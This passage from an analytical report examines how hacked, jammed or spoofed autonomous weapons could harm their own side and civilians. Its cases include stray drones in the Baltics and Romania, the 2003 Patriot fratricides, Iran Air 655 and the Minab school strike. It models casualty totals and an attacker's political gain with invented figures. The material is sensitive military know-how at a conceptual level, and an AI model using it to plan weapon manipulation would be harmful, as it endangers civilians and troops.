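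Russia tried to use the incidents against Ukraine and its allies. It accused the Baltic states of opening their airspace to Ukrainian attacks, but they and Ukraine denied this. On 19 May its foreign intelligence service claimed that Ukrainian drone personnel were at Latvian bases and said it knew where Latvia's "decision-making centers" were. Former president Dmitry Medvedev suggested that the Baltic countries invoke NATO's mutual defence clause against Ukraine. Russia could exploit the stray drones this way whether or not it had aimed them, so its propaganda is weak evidence that it planned the incidents.

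Finland closed a section of airspace and restricted shipping off its southern coast because of the risk of stray drones, according to GDN Online. NATO decided to expand its Baltic air-policing mission into an air-defence mission and give pilots more freedom to destroy threatening objects, УНІАН reported. Shooting down a stray drone can be risky, and Herem said pilots hold fire when a low-flying drone has civilians behind it or is very close to the Russian border.

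### Two strikes in Romania

A drone injured civilians in a third country on 29 May 2026, but apparently because of physical damage rather than spoofing. A Russian Geran-2 hit a block of flats in Galați, Romania, and burned a 53-year-old woman and her 14-year-old son. President Nicușor Dan said that Ukrainian air defences had probably hit the drone over the nearby Ukrainian town of Reni and changed its course, according to Topky's *Nové DETAILY o drone, ktorý zasiahol bytovku na území NATO*. A technical investigation confirmed that the drone was Russian, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Romanian investigation confirms Russian origin of Geran-2 drone that fell in Galati* reported, but its origin does not show what changed its course.

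A Romanian general said Russia had not attacked Romania deliberately. Romania still expelled the Russian consul in Constanța and closed the consulate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian drone targeting Ukraine goes astray, crashes into apartment building* (2026). The Baltic states and Finland took no comparable step against Ukraine over its stray drones. Romania's response was harsher partly because people were injured, and also because Russia had sent the drone to attack Ukraine, a friendly country that was defending itself when its own drones strayed.

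A week later, on 5 June, a Ukrainian naval drone exploded in the port of Constanța. Ukraine's navy said that Russian electronic warfare had disrupted the drone and that it had drifted towards Romania (Popescu, 2026, *Constanța drone explosion*). Ukraine later told Romania that it had lost contact with four such drones near Sevastopol, about 250 kilometres from the Romanian coast, on the afternoon before the explosion (Popescu, 2026, *Ukraine confirms loss of control over four naval drones*). If that account is right, Russia could set live explosives adrift by cutting the drone's link, without taking control of it, but could not choose where they would go off.

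None of the weapons in the table is known to have selected its own target. "Preset target" means people apparently chose the destination before launch.

| Case | Degree of autonomy | Method | Intended or accidental | Who was harmed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RQ-170, Iran, 2011 | Remotely operated, with autopilot; unarmed | Spoofing, according to Iran; malfunction, according to the US | Intended, if Iran's account is true | Nobody | Strong for the capture, weak for spoofing |
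| Texas researchers' test, 2012 | Autopilot with a safety pilot; unarmed | Spoofing | Intended, with the owner's consent | Nobody | Strong |
| Field in Estonia, August 2025 | Probably preset target | Unknown | No sign that anyone aimed it at Estonia | Nobody | Strong for Ukrainian origin, none for the cause |
| Four drones in Finland, March–April 2026 | Probably preset target | Jamming, combined with wind | Jamming intended; crashes in Finland apparently accidental | Nobody | Strong |
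| Auvere power station, March 2026 | Probably preset target | Jamming or spoofing suspected | No sign that anyone aimed it at Estonia | Nobody; chimney damaged | Weak for the cause |
| Rēzekne oil depot, May 2026 | Preset target | Spoofing likely | Disputed | Nobody; depot damaged | Moderate for spoofing, weak for deliberate aim |
| Shootdown over Estonia, May 2026 | Probably preset target | Jamming or spoofing likely | Disputed | Nobody | Moderate for interference, weak for deliberate aim |
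| Flats in Galați, May 2026 | Probably preset target | Hit by air defences | Apparently accidental | Two civilians injured | Strong for Russian origin, moderate for the cause |
| Port of Constanța, June 2026 | Remotely operated naval drone | Loss of command link, probably through jamming | No sign that anyone aimed it at the port | No confirmed casualties | Moderate; relies on Ukraine's account |

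## How much direct harm could a compromised system do to its own side and to civilians?

The Russian drone that hit a block of flats in Galați injured two people and could do no further harm because it destroyed itself in the attack. A compromised weapon that can fire repeatedly could do much more harm, and the total depends largely on how long it takes someone to stop it. Scharre's concept of damage potential combines this delay with the hazard of the task and its setting.

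The hazard depends on the munitions, the kind of target and the surroundings. A weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets tanks or radars, and either is more dangerous in a city than at sea. The harm a weapon can do before someone corrects it depends on its rate of fire, the number of munitions it carries and its range. A long-range bomber with 18 tonnes of bombs could therefore do far more damage than a small drone with a pistol, even if both choose their own targets.

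Scharre compares four radar-hunting weapons that share a faulty seeker, which mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars:

- A HARM missile can hit the wrong object only if one lies in its limited field of view during its short flight. The pilot can then stop firing.
- A Harpy also makes at most one wrong attack, but its longer and wider search makes it more likely to find something to attack wrongly.
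- A reusable drone that needs a person's approval for each target might send one missile astray before its operator intervenes.
- A reusable drone that needs no approval could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles. It might stay airborne for 8 to 24 hours and cover thousands of miles.

Both drones were hypothetical when Scharre wrote in 2016.

A crew can sometimes correct an attack seconds before impact. In April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E were steering a bomb by camera towards the reported position of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. A bomb guided only by the coordinates would probably have hit the church.

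### Fifty weapons, four munitions each

Suppose an enemy compromises fifty weapons at once. Each carries four munitions and fires one every two minutes, starting at minute two. The numbers are invented. The most munitions the fleet can spend is:

N × min(m, ⌊T/τ⌋)

N is the number of weapons, m is the number of munitions each carries, τ is the interval between shots, and T is the time when somebody halts the weapons. The half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. If the interval is two minutes and a supervisor halts the weapons at minute five, T/τ is 2.5, so each weapon has fired twice.

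| Human control | Munitions spent |
|---|---|
| A supervisor halts the weapons at minute three | Up to 50 |
| A supervisor halts the weapons at minute five | Up to 100 |
| A supervisor halts the weapons at minute nine | Up to 200 |
| Nobody can intervene | Up to 200 |
| A person must approve each shot | 0 to 200, depending on whether operators see through the deception |

The weapons run out of ammunition after eight minutes, so a supervisor who takes nine minutes to understand the problem is too late to save anyone. People can take that long even with the equipment in front of them. Scharre recalls that during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, operators took eight minutes to discover that an emergency cooling valve was closed, and two hours and twenty minutes to discover that another valve was stuck open.

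The order to stop also has to reach every weapon. If ten of the fifty don't receive it at minute five, they fire the rest of their munitions and the total rises from 100 to 120. If the intruder has disabled the stop command throughout the fleet, the total reaches 200, however alert the supervisor is.

If operators must approve each shot, the number of munitions fired varies much more. Suppose each weapon has its own operator, who has a 10% chance of approving a false target, and everyone stops after the first round of strikes. The fleet fires about five munitions on average. But if all fifty operators see the same convincing false picture and keep approving attacks, it fires all 200.

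The number of deaths depends on what the munitions hit. If half of 200 munitions miss or find no target, and each of the others kills two people, 200 people die. A single attack on a crowded target can kill more. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software's part in military accidents, recounts how the American warship Vincennes fired two missiles at an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them and mistook it for a fighter. Their display did not show the rate of climb, so they had to compare altitude readings themselves during a battle.

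### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that detects missiles and aircraft by radar and fires missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it mistakenly shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. These errors are evidence of what happens when an automated weapon misidentifies its own side, though there is no sign that an enemy had manipulated the system.

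Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as a radar-homing (anti-radiation) missile flying straight at the battery. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the software's criteria were very broad because they covered missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to use.

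The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew also had poor information about the surrounding airspace.

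The operators had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They were trained to fire early and trust the system, and they did, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

On 25 March, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed its radar with a missile, but nobody died.

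After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby so that people could check again before the system fired. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who later led the US Army's efforts to improve the vigilance of Patriot crews, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this precaution failed on 2 April. Radar interference had produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Scharre suggests that the missile may have found the aircraft with its own seeker, but Army investigators could not explain why it hit that aircraft.

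*AI and Autonomy in War* (Lewis 2018), a paper for the research organisation CNA, describes the same shootdown differently. It says the software mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile, and an operator approved the attack despite having information to the contrary. Hawley's account is more detailed and explains the standby order's role. In both accounts, a person could have prevented the launch but did not realise what the system was about to do.

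The setting made such errors more likely. Hawley reports that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot had to work in much more crowded skies. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of ballistic missiles in the 30-day campaign, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. The 60 deployed Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 100 mistakes in a million encounters, and could cause deaths.

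Scharre argues that human control prevented many more of these errors. The coincidence behind the loss of the F/A-18 was unlikely to recur, but other friendly aircraft could easily have met the conditions that led to the loss of the Tornado. Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, and one locked onto the F-16 within days. After each shootdown, the operators quickly regained control. If no one had been able to stop Patriot, it might have kept firing at friendly aircraft.

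This judgment is plausible, but it concerns a war that did not happen. Human control also failed to prevent either shootdown. The new standby procedure contributed to the second because the order to get ready effectively became an order to fire.

A more recent case suggests that people can also make a series of such mistakes. On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian attacks, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected and survived. The military was still investigating when Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was believed to be responsible. If a single pilot shot down all three aircraft, human control did not stop the error after the first loss.

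### Mass fratricide

The Patriot shootdowns did not change the course of the war. Scharre is more worried about mass fratricide by weapons that share a flaw, so he thinks militaries should add up the potential damage from all weapons of one type operating at the same time. A commander who judged each of the fifty weapons in the example separately would see a possible loss of four munitions, but the whole fleet could fire 200.

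Scharre thinks human forces are more resistant to this because people differ. One soldier may misread a situation and kill many people, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same time.

This argument is sound for individual misjudgments but weaker for errors that come from training or equipment. Hawley says both Patriot crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The Defense Science Board noted that IFF had performed very poorly in many training exercises before the war, yet nobody had properly fixed it. *Machine Failing* blames this on the way the Pentagon buys software. Contractors tested whether operators could cope with the system's weaknesses only near the end of development, when it was too late to change the basic design. Crews with the same training and faulty equipment may therefore make similar errors, although probably not all within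 a few minutes.

Even before it hits anyone, an armed weapon that stops responding to commands may force troops to keep clear of the whole area in which it could attack. Scharre compares the effect to accidentally laying a minefield.

### Why troops and civilians face different risks

The same compromise can endanger both troops and civilians because the weapon attacks whatever meets its criteria in the area it searches. If an enemy shifts the search area, the weapon may find its owner's vehicles or a civilian petrol station there. If an enemy changes the criteria, the weapon attacks whoever or whatever matches the new ones.

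Troops can defend themselves by radioing the unit that launched the weapon or by shooting back, and they may carry identification signals. Civilians usually have none of these defences. Airliners are a partial exception, since air traffic controllers also use identification friend or foe (IFF) signals to identify and track aircraft.

A radio warning limits the harm by shortening the time to correction. If soldiers under fire got word to the right supervisor by minute five, the weapons in the example would use at most 100 munitions. Civilians would probably call the emergency services, which might not know whose weapons they were or how to reach the operators. If the message took more than eight minutes to get through, all 200 munitions could already have been used.

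However, the troops cannot depend on their advantages. The Tornado's identification system was not working, and an intruder who controls a weapon's software might make the weapon ignore a correct reply. Troops who shoot back can destroy one weapon but may do little against fifty.

Troops are also at greater risk than civilians in some ways. They are often closer to their own weapons. Their vehicles also look more like military targets, so an enemy might need to alter much less to make a drone attack its owner's tanks than to make it attack a bus. Civilians are more exposed when the drone searches a town, or when its target list includes things that they also use.

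### CNA's case that the risk is low

Lewis's paper for CNA concludes that the operational risk from commonly voiced concerns about military AI is low. It examines four:

- AI could destroy humanity.
- Autonomous weapons could be unlawful under the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that appeals to the laws of humanity and the public conscience.
- Nobody could be held accountable for what autonomous weapons do.
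- Autonomous weapons could not distinguish lawful targets from civilians.

Lewis argues that people with these fears sometimes assume a machine with general, humanlike intelligence, and sometimes ignore how militaries use force. Militaries use weapons within a larger process of testing, training, legal review, rules of engagement and mission planning. If software can recognise a missile but not an insurgent without a uniform, a military should use it only against missiles.

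There is evidence that this wider process can save lives. Commanders of the international force in Afghanistan changed their planning and tactics to reduce civilian deaths. They looked for alternatives to artillery and air strikes, and spent more time learning what normal activity in an area looked like. The force then caused fewer civilian casualties. Similar care with autonomous weapons, such as keeping them out of towns, would reduce the damage they could do.

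But Lewis's "low" verdict does not cover hacking or spoofing, because neither is among the four concerns. An enemy can deceive a weapon that lacks general intelligence. Careful planning also happens mostly before launch, while a false signal can take effect afterwards and move the weapon out of the area that planners chose.

Lewis also describes attacks on civilians and fratricide as "serious and immediate risks" of military AI and autonomy. He warns that weapons operating without communications lose the chance to have errors corrected, and that nobody may be there to override a bad decision. He also describes cases in which the data are consistent but misleading, which is what a good spoofer tries to achieve. He proposes comparing data from several systems, which would help unless the enemy could deceive them all.

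### Do small magazines, short ranges and narrow target lists limit the harm?

One could still expect the harm to be small because many autonomous weapons carry little ammunition, do not travel far and attack only certain kinds of target. There is too little public information about the weapons in use by 2026 to test this fully, but a few systems show where these limits hold.

Small magazines limit what one weapon can do. The Harpy and the Zaporizhzhia drone can each attack only once. But the total number of attacks depends on how many weapons are in the air together. Compromising the Zaporizhzhia drone's whole group would have allowed about six attacks, and two hundred single-use drones could make as many attacks as the fifty weapons in the example. Ukraine's attacks around the Gulf of Finland, although probably on preset targets, show that forces can launch thousands of cheap weapons within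 a week. An owner who notices the problem can stop further launches, so the greatest danger comes from weapons launched close together in time.

A gun that defends a base has too short a range to hit a distant city, but the people within its range are likely to include the troops it protects, friendly aircrew and local civilians. Its crew can disable it by hand, which greatly reduces the damage it could do. A Harpy or a long-range attack drone, like those that strayed from Ukraine's attacks into other countries, can reach people much farther away.

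A narrow target list helps if the weapon identifies objects correctly and civilians don't own the same kinds of objects. Patriot's list in 2003 was narrow. According to the Defense Science Board, it was assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, yet it shot down two. Even perfect identification would not protect civilians who own objects on the list, such as the propane tanks that the Zaporizhzhia drone apparently looked for.

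## How does an attack on civilians become political damage?

A deceived weapon that hits a crowded market leaves its owner's forces as strong as before, but the owner may lose much more than if the weapon had destroyed one of the owner's ammunition trucks. Wars depend on people who can withdraw their help, such as villagers who report hidden bombs, voters at home, and allied governments that lend airfields. An enemy who can choose the target may therefore prefer a strike with no military value.

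If the enemy killed civilians with its own weapons, it would take the blame. Redirecting the owner's weapon shifts the blame to the owner, at least at first. But the victims may belong to the community the enemy claims to defend, and the attack may reveal a flaw in the weapon that the enemy could have saved for a battle. An enemy about to launch an offensive would probably rather turn the weapons on the owner's troops.

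### Local support

An army fighting insurgents usually has enough firepower but can't tell who the insurgents are, while local civilians often can. Condra and Shapiro (2010), in *Who Takes the Blame?*, argue that civilians tell government forces less after those forces kill civilians, and more after insurgents kill civilians. With fewer tips, the forces carry out fewer successful raids and arrests, so the insurgents can attack more often.

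They tested this with weekly data on civilian deaths and insurgent attacks in each of Iraq's 104 districts from February 2004 to February 2009. Insurgent attacks on the American-led Coalition rose after Coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents did. The effects lasted less than four weeks and were strongest in mixed and highly urban districts.

Two other papers examined the tips themselves. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* used declassified records from Iraq and found that Coalition forces received fewer tips after government forces accidentally killed civilians, and more after insurgents killed them. *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, by Wright, Condra and colleagues, found that Afghans gave security forces more intelligence after insurgents harmed civilians. This supports the explanation, but it isn't fully independent confirmation because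 Condra and Shapiro also worked on the Afghan paper.

In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010), Luke Condra, Joseph Felter, Radha Iyengar and Jacob Shapiro compared Afghan districts where violence had previously followed similar trends. After a typical incident in which international forces harmed civilians, an average-sized district had about six additional violent incidents over the next six weeks. The delay suggested to them that people were taking revenge, since a loss of tips should have had a faster effect. They found no similar reaction in Iraq, although Condra and Shapiro did find one there in a separate study. The Iraqi result seems to depend on the method and on how soon after the deaths researchers look for an effect.

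Researchers could not assign civilian deaths to districts at random, and heavy fighting both kills civilians and tends to lead to more fighting. These estimates are therefore only as good as their adjustments for earlier violence. They also cover only the short term. Condra and Shapiro acknowledge that an action might increase attacks for a few weeks and still help to end a war later.

Killing civilians does not always strengthen the other side. Condra and Shapiro cite a 2009 study by Jason Lyall, who found that random Russian artillery fire on Chechen villages reduced later insurgent attacks from those villages. Fear, or the destruction itself, may have outweighed anger. The argument about tips also applies less well to a war between two regular armies, which can usually find each other without tips from civilians.

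### Who gets the blame

In early 2011, Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai surveyed 2,754 people in 204 villages in five mainly Pashtun provinces of Afghanistan for *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (2013). Asking villagers directly whether they supported the Taliban would have been dangerous and produced unreliable answers, so the researchers asked some people what they thought of a policy such as prison reform, and asked others about the same policy but said that the Taliban or the international force, ISAF, supported it. The difference between the groups' answers indicated how people felt about the Taliban or ISAF.

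People who had suffered harm from ISAF supported it less and the Taliban more, but harm from the Taliban did not increase support for ISAF. One explanation is that people excuse harm done by their own group but treat harm done by outsiders as proof of bad character. The Taliban were mostly Pashtun, while ISAF was foreign.

This seems to conflict with the finding that Afghans gave more tips after insurgents harmed civilians, but a villager may report the man who planted a bomb without liking foreign soldiers any better.

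Neither the survey nor the studies of violence involved hacked weapons. If people react to a spoofed weapon in the same way, the enemy's benefit depends on whom they blame and which group they belong to. Let G be the enemy's political gain if people blame the weapon's owner, C its political loss if they learn the truth, and q the chance that they learn it. The attack is politically worthwhile for the enemy if:

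(1 − q)G > qC, or equivalently q < G / (G + C)

If people punish both sides equally for the same harm, G equals C, and the attacker can expect a net gain as long as the chance of exposure is below 50%. If local insurgents spoof a foreign army's drone, their community might forgive them so readily that C is only a fifth of G, which raises the threshold to 83%. The reverse might be true for a foreign state that spoofs a weapon belonging to the victims' own army. If G is a fifth of C, the threshold falls to 17%.

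These ratios are invented, but they show why a foreign force among people who distrust it is especially vulnerable. The formula leaves out the military value of the flaw and any retaliation. It also assumes that the owner escapes blame once the truth is known, although people might still resent the owner for sending a weapon that an enemy could hijack.

The measured effects lasted only weeks, so an enemy would gain most by timing the strike shortly before an offensive, or by repeating it. But repetition gives investigators more evidence, which raises q.

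### Voters and allies

Americans and Britons tend to support military action less when they expect it to kill more foreign civilians, though the effect is moderate. A government's response can make the political damage worse. In September 2009, a German colonel called in an American air strike on two hijacked fuel tankers near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, which killed dozens of civilians. In November, evidence emerged that the German defence ministry had withheld information about the civilian deaths. Franz Josef Jung, who had been defence minister at the time of the strike but had since moved to another ministry, resigned from the cabinet, and Germany's top military officer also lost his post.

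A spoofed weapon could easily cause the same problem. If the weapon's records show an attack on a legitimate target, its owner may sincerely deny responsibility in the first few days and then have to retract the denial.

Allies can restrict a war more directly than voters can. In February 2013, after an air strike killed ten civilians in Kunar province, Afghan president Hamid Karzai forbade Afghan troops to call in foreign air support in residential areas. American officials had feared losing Afghan consent for years. In 2009 Robert Gates, then US defence secretary, told the Senate he worried that Afghans would come to see the Americans "as part of the problem" (quoted in Condra and Shapiro). An ally may also object before anyone dies, as Estonia did when stray Ukrainian drones entered its airspace.

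### Propaganda and withdrawal

An enemy can publicise pictures of dead civilians far from where they died, in the hope of attracting recruits, money and diplomatic support. In Afghanistan, however, Condra et al. found no sign that civilian deaths in one area increased insurgent violence elsewhere. People seem to have reacted to deaths near them rather than to news of deaths in other areas. This finding covers only violence within Afghanistan, so it doesn't rule out effects on donors, foreign volunteers or governments.

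After such an attack, the owner may also restrict or withdraw its own weapons, which helps the enemy. Shapiro (2014), in *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties*, writes that American commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan struggled for years over how much risk their troops should accept to protect civilians. In 2009 they tightened the rules on the use of force in Afghanistan, partly because civilian deaths were reducing local cooperation.

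For an autonomous weapon, the restriction could go much further, because the owner may not know whether the rest of the fleet has the same flaw. If one redirected drone makes the owner ground the other 199, the enemy has put 200 drones out of action by compromising one. Vignard predicted this loss of trust. Grounding the drones may still be right, since flying them could cause more deaths. An owner who can quickly identify the flaw and show which drones have it will ground fewer of them, and for less time.

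### Iran Air 655

In July 1988, the crew of the American warship Vincennes mistakenly shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. Nobody had tampered with the ship, but the aftermath is still useful evidence because an advanced weapon system had killed people who posed no threat to it.

On the day of the shootdown, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the aircraft had been outside the commercial air corridor and descending towards the ship. The Navy's own inquiry found that the aircraft had been inside the corridor, climbing, and transmitting a civilian identification code. The correction came in August, after the first account had spread around the world.

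The immediate political damage to the United States was small. The UN Security Council expressed distress at the deaths but did not condemn the Americans, whose warships stayed in the Gulf. In polls that month, most Americans considered the attack justified in the circumstances. In 1990 the captain received a medal for his service in command of the ship.

The shootdown may even have helped the United States in the short term. About two weeks later, Iran accepted the UN ceasefire that Washington wanted in the Iran-Iraq war. Iran had already suffered serious defeats that spring, so the loss of the airliner was at most one cause. But many Iranians believed the attack was deliberate, and it may have convinced some of their leaders that the United States was ready to enter the war against them. An enemy that spoofs a weapon to embarrass its owner could likewise end up helping the owner if the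 attack frightens the victims' government into concessions.

The political damage lasted much longer than the crisis. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability. Iran still commemorates the dead each year. When President Trump threatened to attack 52 Iranian sites in January 2020, President Hassan Rouhani told him to remember the number 290, the number of people killed.

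### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The missiles flew to a target that people had approved based on incorrect information.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show walls and separate entrances dividing it from the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and brightly painted walls by 2018. According to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, an American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued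 to list the site as a Guard facility.

Staff at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the attack, entered the site and other possible targets into the Maven Smart System. This Palantir software combines more than 150 kinds of data and uses AI to help plan operations. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it is unclear why they expected this.

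The officials also blamed decisions that had nothing to do with AI. The White House wanted an overwhelming first attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school, and the officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

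The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what is known about AI's role comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | Strong: fragments, video and satellite images, although the US has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| The targeting database was out of date | Strong: officials' accounts, and images that show how the site had changed |
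| Staff relied too much on Maven | Moderate: anonymous officials involved in the inquiry |
| Maven, or the language model Claude that the military used with it, caused the error | Unproven: senators and the press raised the possibility; Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault |
| An enemy tampered with the data or software | None: nobody has reported this |

At Minab, therefore, bad data passed through both software and human review, and a false record planted by an enemy might do the same. An intruder who changed a school's entry in a targeting database would not need to spoof the missile. The accident does not show how hard it would be to get into such a database, or whether reviewers would notice a recent change more readily than an old mistake.

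Iran publicized the strike extensively. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* quotes posts in which Iran's embassy in South Africa wrote about the empty seats as schools prepared to reopen, and its embassy in Austria demanded punishment for the commanders. Iran's national football team held up pink and purple backpacks before a match in March. Six months after the strike, Iran's foreign minister attended the opening of an exhibition about the school.

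People with no reason to support Tehran also condemned the attack. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni of Italy, a NATO ally, called the deaths a massacre. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and on a sports complex in Lamerd. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the finding is not binding but could support later cases in international courts.

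At home, the strike gave critics of the war a specific failure to investigate. In March, 46 senators demanded answers from President Trump, who had said Iran was responsible. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that, by October, Hegseth's advisers were telling Pentagon staff they intended to hold back the report on the strike until after the elections. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. If electoral concerns influenced the timing, officials evidently expected the report to be damaging.

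On 9 November, Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, introduced eight articles of impeachment against Hegseth. The fourth accused him of dismantling safeguards that Congress had required and thereby causing the deaths at the school, according to CBS News' *Why is Hegseth facing impeachment?* The next day the House of Representatives voted 211 to 204 to send the resolution to a committee, which effectively ended the effort. CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution* reports that Massie was the only Republican who sided with the Democrats and that the effort was largely about the war as a whole.

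We therefore can't say how much of this damage the school strike caused. Congress had already voted in June to end American involvement in the war, and the other articles covered matters such as the raid that captured Venezuela's president. The war continued into its ninth month despite the deaths, the UN finding and the vote in Congress. The war's unpopularity probably made the strike more politically damaging to the government, and the strike gave people another reason to oppose the war.

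The military did not withdraw the software. Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some errors. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Biden administration built up the civilian-harm teams that Hegseth later cut. An enemy might not be able to make the United States give up a useful weapon by causing one terrible strike, especially if American officials blamed the data or the staff instead.

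## Would anyone believe that the weapon had been hacked?

After an autonomous weapon kills people in a market, its owner has to explain what happened, often before its own engineers know. Four explanations compete:

- Intent: the owner meant to attack the market.
- Error: someone gave the weapon the wrong coordinates, an outdated target list or too large a search area.
- Malfunction: the sensors or software failed without any outside interference.
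- Manipulation: an adversary altered the weapon's behaviour.

Noncombatants' deaths can result from both manipulation and error, as when an enemy exploits a software flaw that the weapon's owner knew about but left unrepaired.

### What remains after the strike

All four can leave the same wreckage. A single-use drone may destroy its own computer when it explodes. After the strike on the Auvere power station, too little of the drone remained to identify it reliably. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) imagines an American drone that classifies a Chinese air-defence radar as hostile and fires first. The clash destroys both machines and their logs, so nobody can find out why either machine acted as it did, and each government accuses the other of starting the fight.

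If a counterfeit signal pushed the weapon off course, even an intact log will show that the weapon reached the right coordinates. Investigators would have to compare the log with evidence the enemy did not tamper with, such as a radar track, a video or recordings from nearby receivers. An intruder who controlled the software might also have rewritten the log. Leys discusses a Defense Science Board proposal for a "black box" that would record why a weapon acted as it did, but points out that a report written afterwards has limited use if fighting has already begun.

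There may also be few witnesses. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that having fewer soldiers on the battlefield makes it easier to hide war crimes from the public and even from a country's own leaders.

An owner who has proof of a hack may keep it secret to avoid showing other enemies the flaw. Naming the culprit might also reveal how the owner's intelligence services traced the attack. An honest owner therefore has good reasons to say "we were hacked" and give no details, but a dishonest owner can just as easily do the same.

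### A true defence and a false excuse

| | People believe the owner | People do not believe the owner |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy hacked the weapon | A true defence succeeds. Blame shifts to the enemy, although people may ask why the weapon was so easy to hack. | The owner takes the blame for the enemy's act. |
| Nobody hacked the weapon | A false excuse succeeds. The owner escapes blame, and an innocent state may face retaliation. | The excuse fails, and the owner has to answer for both the deaths and the lie. |

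How much the statement should change anyone's mind depends on how often owners would make it falsely. Let h be the chance of a hack before the owner says anything, a the chance that an owner claims a hack when there was one, and b the chance that an owner claims a hack when there was none. After the claim, the chance that the weapon really was hacked is:

ha / (ha + (1 − h)b)

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a hack caused an attack, and an 80% chance that the weapon's owner would claim a hack if there was one. If owners also claim a hack in 2% of the cases without one, a claim raises the chance of a hack from 5% to 68%. If they do so in 20% of those cases, it raises the chance to only 17%, and if they do so in 80%, the claim changes nothing. Every false claim that comes to light therefore makes later true claims less credible, including those of other governments.

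Independent evidence can make up for this. In the 17% case, a recording of a suspicious signal that is 20 times as likely after a hack as otherwise would raise the chance to 81%. These numbers are invented, but the Baltic incidents are consistent with this pattern. Governments in the region readily accepted Ukraine's claim of Russian interference, which they could check for themselves, but mostly did not repeat its claim that Russia had aimed the drones.

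### Commanders, operators, makers and machines

Researchers have run several experiments on whom people blame when an autonomous weapon kills someone it should not have. None of those described here tested what happens when the owner says an enemy hacked the weapon.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) told 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. In half the versions of the story, the pilot was an experienced human, and in the other half it was an AI system that made its own decisions. Each participant read one version and rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general on a scale from 1 to 7.

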